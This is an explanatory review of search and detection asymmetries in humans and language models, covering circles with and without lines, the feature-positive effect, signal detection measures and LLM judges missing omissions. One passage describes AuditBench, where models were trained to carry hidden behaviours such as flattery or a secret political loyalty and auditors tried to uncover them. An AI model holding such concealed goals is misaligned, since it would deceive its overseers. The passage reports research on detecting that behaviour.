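# Directional asymmetries in odd-one-out judgments by humans and language models

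## What a directional asymmetry in odd-one-out judgments is

In an odd-one-out judgment, a person or model picks the one item in a set that differs from all the others. The item can stand out by having something the others lack or by lacking something they have. These are the two directions of the judgment, and a directional asymmetry is a difference in how well or how fast a judge handles them. People often find the first direction easier. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with simple shapes on a screen. Researchers now ask a related question about language models, because people use them to look for faults in documents and in other models, and many of those faults are omissions.

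A human or machine judge might be given two sets of eight chatbot replies to the question of whether ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain, and asked to name the odd reply in each set. In the first set, only one reply includes a warning for people on blood thinners. That reply is a feature-present target because it has a property the others lack. In the second set, seven replies include the warning, and the one without it is a feature-absent target.

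The replies are invented, but the fault is common. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical answers, describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered low-stakes points well but often left out urgent ones, including warnings about treatments that could harm the patient.

Suppose the judge works through 100 sets of each kind and finds the odd reply 90 times when it is the only one with the warning, but only 60 times when it is the only one without. Guessing cannot produce this gap. Someone who guesses among m items is right 1/m of the time (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*), which here is 1 in 8 in both directions, or 12 to 13 sets in 100. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because with this many trials a gap of 30 points is about five times its standard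 error. Both kinds of set also involve the same difference, between a reply with the warning and a reply without it. A research summary from the Psychonomic Society illustrates this with letters. The difference between a Q and an O is the same whichever is the odd one out, yet people find a Q among Os much more easily than an O among Qs.

Treisman and Souther (1985) named the pattern in *Search Asymmetry*, following an experiment in which people looked for a circle with a line through it among plain circles, or for a plain circle among circles with lines. They relied mainly on search times, and their key measure was the search slope, the extra time people took for each added item. When the slope is near zero, people find the target about as fast among twelve items as among six.

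In every such comparison, the judge might do worse in one direction only because the replies in that set vary more. Seven replies with a warning may each word it differently, which adds variation that is absent when the seven have no warning. Rosenholtz (2001) explained some reported asymmetries in visual search without assuming that search itself works differently in the two directions. An experimenter can at least partly remove this difference in variation by using the same warning sentence in every reply that should have one.

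### A missing feature, a missing target and a reluctant judge

People mix up feature-absent targets and target-absent trials because both involve an absence. With a feature-absent target, one of the eight replies lacks the warning, and the right answer is to point to that reply. On a target-absent trial, none of the replies is odd, and the right answer is to say so.

| The judge looks for | Odd reply in the set | No odd reply in the set |
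|---|---|---|
| a reply with the warning | 1 with, 7 without | 0 with, 8 without |
| a reply without the warning | 7 with, 1 without | 8 with, 0 without |

A search asymmetry is a difference between the two rows of the middle column. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, lists the difference between the middle and right-hand columns as a separate regularity. In hard searches, people usually take longer to confirm that no target is there than to find one, because they have to inspect more of the display. This holds whether or not the target lacks a feature.

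A general reluctance to say "yes" can look like both effects. Asked "Is there an odd reply here?", a cautious judge answers "no" when in doubt, so it misses odd replies but rarely reports one that isn't there. In the hardest color-and-letter search that Wick ran, two of the weaker models fell to about 50% correct on displays of 32 letters, and almost all errors were misses. Half the displays contained a target, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about the same.

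The effect of such a habit depends on how the question is worded. A judge that leans toward "yes" will overlook missing warnings when asked whether a reply contains the warning, but will report the warning missing when it is present if asked whether it is missing. Picking one reply out of eight avoids the problem, since the judge has to choose something on every trial. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that such a task involves no threshold for saying "yes", provided the judge does not favor one position from the start.

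### Telling sensitivity from bias

In most practical checking, the judge sees one reply and either flags it or lets it pass, rather than choosing among eight. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. A judge that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In his encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and compute an accuracy score from that.

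Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from bias, both of which affect each of the two rates. Sensitivity is how well the judge's evidence distinguishes flawed items from sound ones. Bias is how readily the judge says "yes", which depends on how much evidence it requires. Separating the two helps in choosing a remedy for poor results. For example, factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in bias, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help.

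To illustrate the difference, suppose four of the eight replies include the warning and the other four are copies of them without it. A judge scores each reply for completeness from 0 to 10, without seeing the others.

| Reply | Score with the warning | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

If the judge flags every score of 3 or lower, it catches two of the four flawed replies and raises one false alarm, on the sound version of D. If it flags every score of 7 or lower, it catches all four and raises three false alarms. Raising the threshold doubles the detection rate from 50% to 100% without changing any score, so anyone who saw only that rate would wrongly think the judge had become good at spotting omissions.

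The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on where the line is. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible line. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area beneath it is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed case looks more suspicious to the judge than a randomly chosen sound one. In 10 of the table's 16 pairings of a flawed reply with a sound one, the flawed reply has the lower score, so the AUC is 10/16, or 0.625. A coin flip would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

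Another common measure of sensitivity is d′, the distance between the flawed and the sound items in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Wixted compares one person who scores 84% and 16% on the two rates with another who scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0. The second detects more and is no better at telling the two kinds of item apart. (The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. The AUC needs no such assumption, which is one reason to prefer it for applied work.)

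Paired discrimination is a more forgiving test. It compares each flawed item only with its own sound twin and counts how often the judge scores the flawed one lower, with a tie worth half. Chance is again 0.5. In the table, the judge scores the flawed version lower in all four pairs, so paired discrimination is 1.0, while the same scores gave an AUC of 0.625. The judge takes off a point for the missing warning every time, but the replies differ so much in other ways that one score on its own is weak evidence of whether the warning is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models as checkers of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They treat paired discrimination as a ceiling on what a judge could do, because in real use nobody has the twin.

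Fox and colleagues also observed a shift in a judge's threshold for flagging a flaw. When they told the judge to check that medical texts were complete as well as correct, its detection rate rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC was about 0.8 under both wordings. Although the flaws in these texts were wrong statements, not omissions, the result shows that a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a judge is better at telling flawed texts from sound ones.

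The line can also move the other way. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave one judge a stricter prompt. The judge had preferred one of two equally good answers in 25.8% of comparisons, and it stopped doing so under the new prompt. But its correct choices between a better answer and a slightly worse one fell from 94% to 50%. The data are not enough to tell whether the judge only became more cautious or also became less able to detect the difference.

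A new setting can change sensitivity as well as bias. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, both raised sensitivity and shifted the threshold. Bias also cannot explain sensitivity that is reliably below chance. As Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*, a bias shifts the threshold for all items alike, so it cannot make sound items look worse than flawed ones. If a judge's sensitivity is reliably below chance, its evidence ranks flawed items above sound ones.

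### What the judge can see

Experiments on missing things differ in what they put before the judge, and most of them fit one of three arrangements.

When the judge sees all eight replies together, the set itself shows what is normal. Seven replies carry the warning, so even a judge with no knowledge of medicine can find the one that doesn't. Visual search experiments work this way.

When the complete original is in view, the judge compares a full reply with a copy that has something cut out, and has to name the missing part. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from poems, number sequences and code changes. The models they tested with both inserted and deleted lines found the inserted ones far more reliably. Medical knowledge would not help much here either, because the task is to compare two texts.

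A judge relying on expectation alone sees a single reply that lacks the warning, and nothing in the text marks the gap. The judge has to know that ibuprofen calls for a warning, remember this while reading, and be confident that it would have noticed the warning if it were there. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, describe human perception of absence similarly. The senses signal what is present, and people must use their beliefs about what they would have detected to infer what is absent. They add that at any moment far more things are absent than present. For a judge of drug advice, this means the list of possible omissions has no obvious end.

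Some studies fall in between. Fox and colleagues let judges read the transcript of the consultation but gave them no complete note to compare with, so the judges had to work out which facts in the transcript belonged in the note.

A result from one arrangement may not hold in another because the judge can go wrong at a different step. A model may do well when seven other replies supply the standard, but accept a reply shown alone because the missing warning never comes up in its reasoning. Another model, with a good checklist for drug questions, could judge the lone reply correctly but lose track when comparing two long texts. The other replies can also mislead. If none of the eight replies carries the warning, a judge that finds no odd one out is right, even though all eight are flawed. If exactly one carries it, the odd one out is the only sound reply in the set.

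This matters for the machine checkers now in use. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a large language model (LLM) judge as a powerful model combined with instructions for evaluating the output of other models. Usami and colleagues count any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software as a new judge with its own error rates.

An automated auditor is a language model, often an agent with tools, that has the wider task of investigating how another model behaves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one hidden behavior each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an auditor question them. The auditor was told that there was something to find, but not what it was, and had to submit ten guesses at the end.

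A missing behavior is something a model should do in a given situation but does not. An auditor looking for one usually has only its own expectations to compare the model's reply with. For example, an auditor that asks about ibuprofen gets one reply without a warning. It does not also get seven better replies, or a complete version from which someone cut the warning. The auditor must also have thought to ask about a drug in the first place. An auditor that can ask an earlier version of the model the same question is an exception, because it can compare the two replies.

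People can also supply the expectation from outside. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), whoever writes a medical test case lists the omissions that would endanger the patient before seeing any reply. An assessor then flags replies that contain any of those omissions. An unflagged reply has avoided the listed omissions but may still lack something that nobody thought to list.

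## Visual search experiments with people

Visual search provides the oldest and clearest evidence of a directional asymmetry. People know what they are looking for, and the experimenter can swap the roles of target and distractor.

### A circle with a line and a circle without

Treisman and Souther gave eight students two decks of cards. Each card showed 1, 6 or 12 circles in irregular positions. In one deck, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through the bottom, and the other circles were plain. In the other deck, the target was a plain circle, and the other circles had the line. Half the cards in each deck had no target. The students pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they didn't, as fast as they could while keeping errors down. Each card stayed in view until they answered.

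The table gives the search slopes, in milliseconds per added circle.

| Target | Cards with the target | Cards without it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line, among plain circles | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain circle, among circles with lines | 19.7 | 38.9 |

In a second experiment, which added triangles, people took about 510 ms to find a shape with a line among 4 items and about 520 ms among 12. Finding a shape without a line took about 630 ms among 4 items and 780 ms among 12. These times are estimates from Treisman and Souther's linear fits to their data.

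In the first experiment, the students missed the plain circle 13.9% of the time when it was the target on a card with 12 circles. They made errors on fewer than 4% of trials in every other condition. They were less accurate as well as slower when searching for the plain circle, so extra care does not explain the difference in speed.

The bottom row of the table also suggests how people look for the plain circle. Someone who checks the circles one at a time and stops at the target will check about half of them on average, but all of them if there is no target. Each added circle should then add twice as much time on cards without a target, and 38.9 is almost exactly twice 19.7. Treisman and Souther concluded that people checked the circles one by one, at about 40 ms each. The circle with a line "popped out", their term for a target whose search time rises by less than 5 or 6 ms per item.

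Some psychologists doubt that a rising slope proves one-by-one checking. People might examine all the items at once and still slow down, because each added item gives them another chance to mistake a companion for the target. *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* cites work by Dosher, Han and Lu (2004), who measured the full time course of a difficult asymmetry search and found that it fitted a parallel process. Even if people do examine the items in parallel, search is still slower in one direction than in the other.

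The wording of the task is another possible cause, since "find the one without a line" is a negative instruction. Treisman and Souther tested this by asking one group to find a green letter among red and black ones, and another group to find a letter that was not green among green ones. Both searches were fast, with slopes of 3 ms per item or less. In these displays, a letter that isn't green is red or black, so people can look for those colors directly. Treisman and Souther call green a substitutive feature because removing it always puts another color in its place, whereas removing the line from a circle puts nothing in its place.

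Chatbot replies can differ in the same two ways. A reply that calls ibuprofen safe for everyone contains a false statement that a reader can notice. A reply that leaves out the safety warning is more like the plain circle, because it has no false statement to notice.

A shape with a piece missing can even be the easy target. In another experiment, Treisman and Souther had people look for a circle with a gap among closed circles, or for a closed circle among circles with gaps. When the gap took up an eighth of the circumference, each added item lengthened the first search by 4.7 ms and the second by 33.6 ms. They suggest that a cut creates two line ends, which the visual system registers directly, while it has no matching response to an unbroken outline.

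That explanation risks being circular. Treisman and Souther wanted to use search asymmetries to find out which of two shapes has a feature that early vision registers. But if the easier target is defined as the one with the feature, no result could contradict the claim that presence is easier to find than absence. The claim needs support from other tasks, such as tests of which differences make one patch of a texture stand out from the rest. The circle with a line through it is the safest case, because the experimenters plainly added the line.

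### Feature-integration theory

Treisman and Souther had predicted the result from an earlier theory. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people see simple features first and whole objects later.

In the first stage, the visual system automatically registers features such as color, orientation and movement across the whole scene at once. Treisman and Souther describe a separate map for each feature, so anything red activates one map and anything vertical activates another. Before attention is involved, a person can detect that a map is active, and roughly how active, but not where the activity is. The features are still "free-floating", meaning that nothing yet ties the red and the vertical line to the same object.

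In the second stage, the person attends to one location at a time, which joins the features there into an object the person can identify. Without attention, people sometimes join features wrongly and may report the color of one shape with the outline of another.

Treisman and Gelade tested the theory with six people, who searched displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The companions were always brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was either a blue letter or an S, search time rose by only 3.1 ms per item. When the target was a green T, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people took about 60 ms to check each one. A green T has the same color as the Xs and the same shape as the brown Ts, so no single map is enough to find it.

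The same explanation applies to the circles. A person looking for the one circle with a line only needs to know whether the map for lines is active. This doesn't help them find the one plain circle, because the other circles activate the map whether or not a plain circle is there. The person has to check the circles one by one for a missing line.

It is still unclear which feature the line adds. Treisman and Souther put loose vertical lines among the plain circles, and the circle with a line still popped out. They inferred that people were responding to something the circle and line form together, such as a crossing or an angle. But when Treisman and Stephen Gormican later tested crossings, a plus sign did not pop out among separate lines and angles.

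### The pooled-response account

Separate maps explain why a person can spot a feature that only the target has, but they don't by themselves explain why a long line is easier to find among short ones than a short line among long ones, since both have length. Treisman and Gormican (1988), in *Feature Analysis in Early Vision*, addressed such cases by considering how much the target changes the total activity in a map. Kawazu's (1988) review of research on visual perception, *ゲシュタルト心理学の流れを汲む最近の視知覚研究*, includes an English summary of Treisman and Gormican's 12 experiments and reproduces their table of results.

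Suppose each line on the card adds 1 to the total signal in the map for lines. With 12 plain circles, the signal is 0. If one of the 12 has a line, the signal is 1. In the reverse display, 12 circles with lines give a signal of 12, and swapping one for a plain circle lowers it to 11. The signal changes by 1 in both cases, but the second change is small compared with the signal that was already there.

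| Circles on the card | Signal when one circle gains a line | Signal when one circle loses its line | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 6 to 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 0 to 1 | 12 to 11 | 8% |
| 24 | 0 to 1 | 24 to 23 | 4% |

The relative size matters because of Weber's law, which says that the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the starting level. If that fraction were 10%, a person could tell at a glance that one of 6 circles had lost its line, but not that one of 12 had. When the target is the only circle with a line, the number of lines goes from 0 to 1 however many plain circles surround it.

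A person who cannot judge the whole card at once can check it one group at a time. With a threshold of 10%, they could split the 12 circles into two groups of 6. This would explain why the slopes in slow searches vary so much. In the gap experiment, the slope for finding a closed circle fell from 33.6 ms to 14.8 ms when the gaps in its companions grew from an eighth of the circle to a quarter. Treisman and Souther suggest that people may take in larger groups at once when each companion differs more from the target.

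The same arithmetic predicts an asymmetry when both shapes have the feature, but to different degrees. In an example from Treisman and Souther, one shape produces 5 units of activity and the other produces 1. When the target is the stronger shape among 11 weaker ones, the total is 16, a third more than the 12 units from a display with no target. When the target is the weaker shape among 11 stronger ones, the total is 56, only 7% less than the 60 units from a display with no target.

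A later restatement, in the Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event*, describes fast search as another way of attending. People can spread their attention over a wide area and pick up its overall properties, such as the color of an autumn hillside, or they can focus on one tree.

### Lines, curves and ellipses

Treisman and Gormican tested the account with lines of different lengths. The long line was 8 mm, and the short one was 5 mm in the easier version. If the signal is proportional to length, replacing one of 12 short lines with a long one raises the total from 60 to 63, or 5%. Replacing one of 12 long lines with a short one lowers it from 96 to 93, or 3%. The long line should therefore be easier to find, and it was. Search time rose by 7.6 ms per item when the target was long and 14.3 ms when it was short.

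They then removed the difference between the companions. The target was now either a 10 mm line or a 5 mm line, and in both cases its companions were 7.5 mm long, so either target changed the total length by 2.5 mm out of 90. The asymmetry vanished, with slopes of 20.4 ms for the longer target and 20.6 ms for the shorter one. This is some of the best evidence for the pooled-response account, because it shows that a short line is hard to find only when the lines around it produce a strong signal.

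In several of the other pairs, neither item obviously lacks anything. These are the slopes for displays that contained the target, again in milliseconds per item.

| Easier direction | Slope | Harder direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted line among vertical lines | 4.6 | Vertical line among tilted lines | 28.3 |
| Curved line among straight lines (slight curve) | 6.1 | Straight line among curved lines | 29.0 |
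| Ellipse among circles | 10.5 | Circle among ellipses | 36.4 |
| Pair of lines among single lines | 1.7 | Single line among pairs | 10.5 |
| Dark grey among lighter grey (similar shades) | 5.8 | Light grey among darker grey | 13.7 |
| Dot outside a rounded shape among dots inside | 8.9 | Dot inside among dots outside | 24.0 |
| Off-shade such as magenta among pure colors | 2.5 | Pure color among off-shades | 4.7 |

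Treisman and Gormican proposed that the visual system treats vertical as a standard and registers tilt as a departure from it. On this account, a tilted line resembles the circle with a line, because it produces most of the activity that a vertical line does, plus some of its own. A vertical line among tilted ones has no feature that the tilted ones lack. The same reasoning applies to curves, which depart from straight lines, and ellipses, which depart from circles.

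The viewing window was rectangular, so "vertical" may have meant only "parallel to the window's edge". When Treisman and Gormican used a round window, the slope for the vertical target fell from 28.3 ms to 17.1 ms, but the tilted target was still much easier, at 2.0 ms. With a tilted frame, the asymmetry reversed, and the slope was 9.6 ms for the tilted target and 3.1 ms for the vertical one. They concluded that the frame partly determines which orientation is the standard. When the target and the other lines were all tilted, but the target by a different amount, neither tilt was slow to find.

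These results fit the idea of a standard and a departure from it, but they fit one-by-one checking less well. One-by-one checking predicts a slope about twice as steep on displays without the target as on displays with it. For the vertical target, the slopes were 28.3 ms with the target and 29.6 ms without it. Across the 37 conditions with steep slopes, however, the ratio of the target-present slope to the target-absent slope averaged 0.53, close to the predicted half.

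Eye movements don't account for the slow searches. Treisman and Gormican asked people to find a short line among longer ones in displays of up to six lines, shown for only 180 ms. Search times still rose with the number of lines. The increase was smaller than with unlimited viewing, mostly because people ran out of time and missed 23% of the targets in the largest displays.

### Displays that are uneven themselves

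Rosenholtz's critique, that one search direction may be harder only because the companions vary more, applies to some experiments on motion. People find a moving dot among still dots more easily than a still dot among moving ones. But if the moving dots go in random directions, they vary in a way that still dots don't, which could alone explain the difference.

Royden, Wolfe and Klempen (2001) made all the moving companions travel in the same direction. The asymmetry became smaller, but a still dot remained harder to find than a moving one. Rosenholtz went further and suggested that the background acts as a companion too. The page or screen doesn't move, so a still dot among moving ones has to stand out from both the moving dots and the still background. This version of the critique is harder to test because every display has a background.

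Variation among the companions cannot explain the original result with circles, because all the plain circles were alike and so were all the circles with lines. In their second experiment, Treisman and Souther added variation by mixing circles and triangles. This made the harder search, for a shape without a line, even harder. Its slope rose from 18.3 ms to 22.6 ms, and from 34.0 ms to 57.8 ms on displays with no target. The slope for a shape with a line rose only from 1.5 ms to 1.8 ms.

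Results were similar for ellipses. The slope for finding a circle among ellipses was 36.4 ms per item when the ellipses all pointed the same way and 44.1 ms when they pointed in different directions. The slope for finding an ellipse among circles stayed near 11 ms in both cases, so variation in orientation accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two searches.

The critique applies more strongly to the experiment with gaps. The gaps faced in different directions, so people searched for the closed circle among circles that varied, but for the circle with a gap among identical circles. The effect of gap size on the search for the closed circle still fits the pooled-response account, but some of the asymmetry could come from this imbalance.

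### Familiar and unfamiliar shapes

Letters and their mirror images pose a different problem, because neither simply lacks a feature the other has. Treisman and Souther discuss experiments by Frith (1974) and by Richards and Reicher (1978), who found that people spot an unfamiliar shape, such as a reversed letter, faster among normal letters than a normal letter among unfamiliar shapes. Even in the faster search, each extra item in Richards and Reicher's experiment added 20 to 25 ms when the target was present, far above the limit for pop-out. Treisman and Souther proposed that people check the items one by one in both searches, but can dismiss a familiar letter more quickly than an unfamiliar shape.

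Wang, Cavanagh and Green (1994) found a case that fits this explanation less easily. Their participants found a mirror-reversed N among normal Ns with a slope of 1 or 2 ms per item, as flat as the slope for a circle with a line. The slope for finding a normal N among reversed ones was 43 ms per item. Wang and colleagues proposed that the visual system might register familiarity itself as a basic feature, in which case novelty would pop out as tilt does.

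Two studies from 2001 tested readers of different scripts to separate the familiarity of the target from that of its companions. Shen and Reingold showed Chinese readers pairs of characters in which both, neither or only one was familiar. Search was more efficient when the companions were familiar, whether or not the target was. If novelty itself made a target pop out, unfamiliar targets should have been easier to find. Malinowski and Hübner tested Slavic readers who knew both the Latin N and the Cyrillic И, which looks like its mirror image. These readers found either letter efficiently among the other.

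The second result shows that an asymmetry can depend on what the searcher has learned. The same two shapes produce a large asymmetry in people who know only one of them and little in people who know both. This result also limits what the presence account can explain. For letters, the better explanation is that people quickly dismiss the familiar letters around the odd one, although this does not explain why the reversed N is so much easier to find than most other reversed letters.

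The presence account remains the best explanation when one shape has an obvious extra part and the companions are uniform, as with the line through the circle. Its pooled form also correctly predicted that the asymmetry between long and short lines would disappear when both had the same companions. For tilted lines and ellipses, the account works only if the visual system treats one shape as the standard, and the reversal with a tilted frame is the strongest reason to think it does.

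### Oddballs in a sequence

In all these experiments, people could look back and forth between the target and the other items. In *Sequential search asymmetry*, Blundon, Rumak and Ward (2017) presented the items one after another, so people could not do this. Each item was a rapid run of five tones in two of their experiments and five colored rings in the other three. In the first experiment, a "flat" run repeated the same tone five times, and a "change" run ended on a different pitch. People listened to a long sequence of one kind of run and had to detect the rare run of the other kind.

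The idea came from remarks by participants in an earlier study. Many had found the rare run easy to notice when it contained a change of pitch, but hard to pick out from the others when it did not.

In the easy tasks, people responded faster to feature-present targets than to feature-absent ones, much as they do in visual search. In the harder tasks, which required close attention to every run, the difference in reaction time disappeared. Sensitivity (d′) was higher for feature-present targets in all five experiments, so people were better at telling those targets from the standard runs even in the harder tasks.

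To help explain the two results, Blundon and colleagues measured the P300, an electrical brain response that occurs after a person detects a target. In the easy tasks, a sharp early part of this response, which psychologists associate with events that draw attention, was prominent only for feature-present targets. The researchers conclude that the asymmetry itself comes from a difference in how well people can tell the targets from the standards, and that the gain in speed comes from strategy. In an easy task, a listener can wait for a change of pitch to catch their attention, but has to follow each run closely to notice that a change did not come. When the task is so hard that both directions need close attention, the speed advantage disappears.

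An experiment that measured only reaction times would thus have missed the asymmetry in the harder tasks. The sounds don't match the circles perfectly, however, because a change of pitch replaces one tone with another. As Blundon and colleagues point out, this makes pitch a substitutive feature like color, and Treisman and Souther found no asymmetry for color. Blundon and colleagues answer that a change run activates two regions of the brain's pitch map, and a flat run only one. A flat run among change runs is then like a plain circle among circles with lines, because it activates nothing that its companions don't. They also describe work by Cusack and Carlyon, who found that people listening to two-second mixtures of sound were better at detecting a warbling tone among pure tones than a pure tone among warbling ones.

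### From visual search to open-ended review

The students in Treisman and Souther's experiments knew exactly which shape they were looking for. They practiced before each condition and heard a low tone when they made a mistake. They could take as long as they liked over each card, and they could see from the other circles what a normal item looked like. Even with this help, they missed about one in seven plain circles on the largest cards. The design can establish that search in one direction is slower or less accurate than in the other when people know the target and can compare it with the other items.

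A person who reads a single chatbot reply to check whether anything important is missing has none of this help. The search slope doesn't apply either, because there is only one reply to look at. The pooled-response account doesn't apply directly, because it says a plain circle is hard to find due to the strong signal from all the lines around it. If people overlook a missing warning in a single reply, the cause must be at least partly different.

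The closest parallel is an older experiment by Ulric Neisser, which Treisman and Souther credit as the first report of a search asymmetry. In 1963 Neisser asked people to search lists in which each line was a string of letters. They took much longer to find the only line without a Q than to find the only one with a Q. Treisman and Souther distinguish this result from their own because a line without a Q can contain any other letters and so has no fixed appearance. People can find it only by checking each line for a Q until they reach one that has none.

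Someone who checks a stack of replies for a particular warning is in much the same position as Neisser's participants, because a reply without the warning can say almost anything else. But the participants knew that the missing letter was a Q, while a reader doing an open-ended review first has to think of what might be missing. None of these experiments measured how often people do that.

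## Experiments on learning, judgment and confidence

In a visual search task, the experimenter tells people which feature to look for, but in a learning task they have to work that out from feedback. They find this much harder, and learn more slowly, when the absence of a feature signals the outcome than when its presence does. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

### Learning from a feature that is there or missing

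Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury described the effect in pigeons in 1969 and 1970. Each bird saw two displays, one at a time, that were identical except for an extra feature on one of them. Pecking brought food only when the feature was present in feature-positive training, and only when it was absent in feature-negative training. The feature was equally informative in both, since the bird could use it on every trial to predict whether food was available. But Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, found that the feature-positive birds learned to tell the displays apart and the feature-negative birds did not.

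Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same pattern in college students. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a typical experiment. The students saw cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle, a square and a circle. They guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned whether they were right. The group for whom good cards had a triangle needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule, while the group for whom good cards had no triangle needed 62.9.

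In another version, each card had two strings of three letters, and the students had to pick the good string. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) reports that they discovered the rule quite easily when a particular letter marked the good string, but could not when the letter's absence marked it. Tufts University's *Concepts*, a guide to a classroom demonstration with numbers, gives a rough idea of the success rates. Most students learn the presence rule within ten trials, and almost nobody learns the absence rule within 20.

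The number of possible rules doesn't explain this. If the cards used seven symbols, as in Rassin's example, each card showed four and left out three, so a student who remembered all seven would have had fewer absences than presences to consider. But the student could see the four symbols on the card and had to remember the missing ones from earlier cards.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Newman and colleagues obtained it in six experiments with different materials, instructions and kinds of feedback. Other researchers have found it in rats, monkeys, honeybees, and four- and five-year-old children. *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986) reports it in adults when the feature was a pair of matching letters instead of one particular letter.

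Hearst later reviewed research on absence in *Psychology and Nothing* (1991). Similar differences also appear outside learning tasks. Eerland describes a proofreading experiment by Healy (1981), in which readers overlooked misprints more often when the wrong letter lacked part of the right one, such as *c* for *e*, than when it added a part, such as *o* for *c*. In an experiment by Fazio, Sherman and Herr (1982), some people pressed a button if a cartoon was funny and did nothing if it wasn't, while others did the reverse. People drew stronger conclusions about their own attitudes from pressing the button than from doing nothing.

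The effect is smaller when the same person tries both kinds of rule. Richardson and Massel (1982) found that people needed 39 trials to discover a presence rule and 59 to discover an absence rule. The difference disappeared when people learned the absence rule after a presence rule about the same letter, and so already knew which letter to watch.

Rassin gave 82 undergraduates ten one-page puzzles. Each page had ten rows of symbols, some with a picture of a cat, and the students had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted the cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five presence puzzles and 2.52 of the five absence puzzles. About 40% of them did better on presence, and 20% did better on absence. The students had no time limit and could see all ten rows at once, so they didn't have to compare rows from memory, which may be why the difference was so small. When another group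 took the test twice, five weeks apart, the two scores correlated at only 0.34, so the test is a poor measure of whether a particular person is prone to the effect.

### Why absences are hard to learn from

Where pigeons peck partly explains the asymmetry. According to the simultaneous discrimination theory, which Sainsbury tested in his thesis, a bird learns which part of the display to peck at. Suppose half the displays show three dots and the other half show two dots and a star. In feature-positive training, a peck at the star always brings food, and a peck at a dot brings food only about half the time. The bird comes to peck only at the star, so it stops pecking when there isn't one. In feature-negative training, a peck at the star never brings food, so the bird pecks at the dots instead. Every display has dots, so it keeps pecking whether or not food is available.

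Sainsbury also tried to shrink the effect by using compact displays, which make it harder for a bird to peck at one part and avoid another. He concluded that his results supported the theory. In *Effects of feature size and pretraining on the feature-positive effect in pigeons*, feature-positive birds learned faster when the feature covered 0.5% of the display, but feature-negative birds learned faster when it covered 7%.

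People don't have to peck at the answer, so their difficulty needs another explanation. Rassin suggests that people are more used to causes that are present, and that it takes less effort to recognize a symbol in view than to recall one that is missing. He adds that nobody has tested these explanations. He also quotes Lotz and colleagues (2012), who concluded that no theory of learning fully accounts for the effect unless people pay more attention to relevant stimuli than to irrelevant ones.

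Another possibility is that people notice an absence only when they expected the thing to be there. The best evidence for this comes from two experiments by Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst (1986), which Eerland describes. People saw two series of line drawings and had to decide whether each drawing in the second series had changed. Those who had not expected a test were better at detecting additions, while those who knew from the start that a test would follow were better at detecting deletions.

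According to the researchers, the two groups compared the drawings in opposite directions. Without a warning, people started from the drawing in front of them and checked it against memory. An added part had no match in memory, so it stood out, but a deleted part was not there to prompt a check. With a warning, people started from the drawing they had memorized and looked for each of its parts in the new one, so they could notice when a part was missing.

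Instructions can also shrink the effect in learning tasks. In a 2014 experiment, Rassin suppressed it by telling people that the solution to some puzzles was the absence of a symbol. In a later experiment, people who had just seen an example of an absence rule did better on other absence rules. But with a warning like Rassin's, people only have to find out which symbol is missing, so it would help less in an open-ended review.

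### Confidence that something is absent

People may also be less sure of an absence than of a presence, even when they are right. In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021) tested the extent of this difference, having published their predictions and methods in advance. In each of six online experiments, about 100 people or slightly more saw one of two shapes for a twentieth of a second, followed by a mask that made it hard to see. They decided which shape it was, then rated their confidence.

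All six pairs produce a search asymmetry. In two pairs, one shape has a part that the other lacks. A Q has an extra stroke and a C has open ends, while an O has neither. Two other pairs differ in a property of the whole shape, either tilt or curvature. The last two pairs involve a departure from what people expect to see, such as a mirror-reversed N. If the brain treats absence as one case of a general default, all six should produce the same pattern.

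Mazor and colleagues predicted that people would be faster and more confident when they reported the "presence" shape. They also predicted that confidence would be a better guide to accuracy for those reports, even after allowing for any general preference for one answer. They measured how well confidence predicted accuracy with an area under the curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

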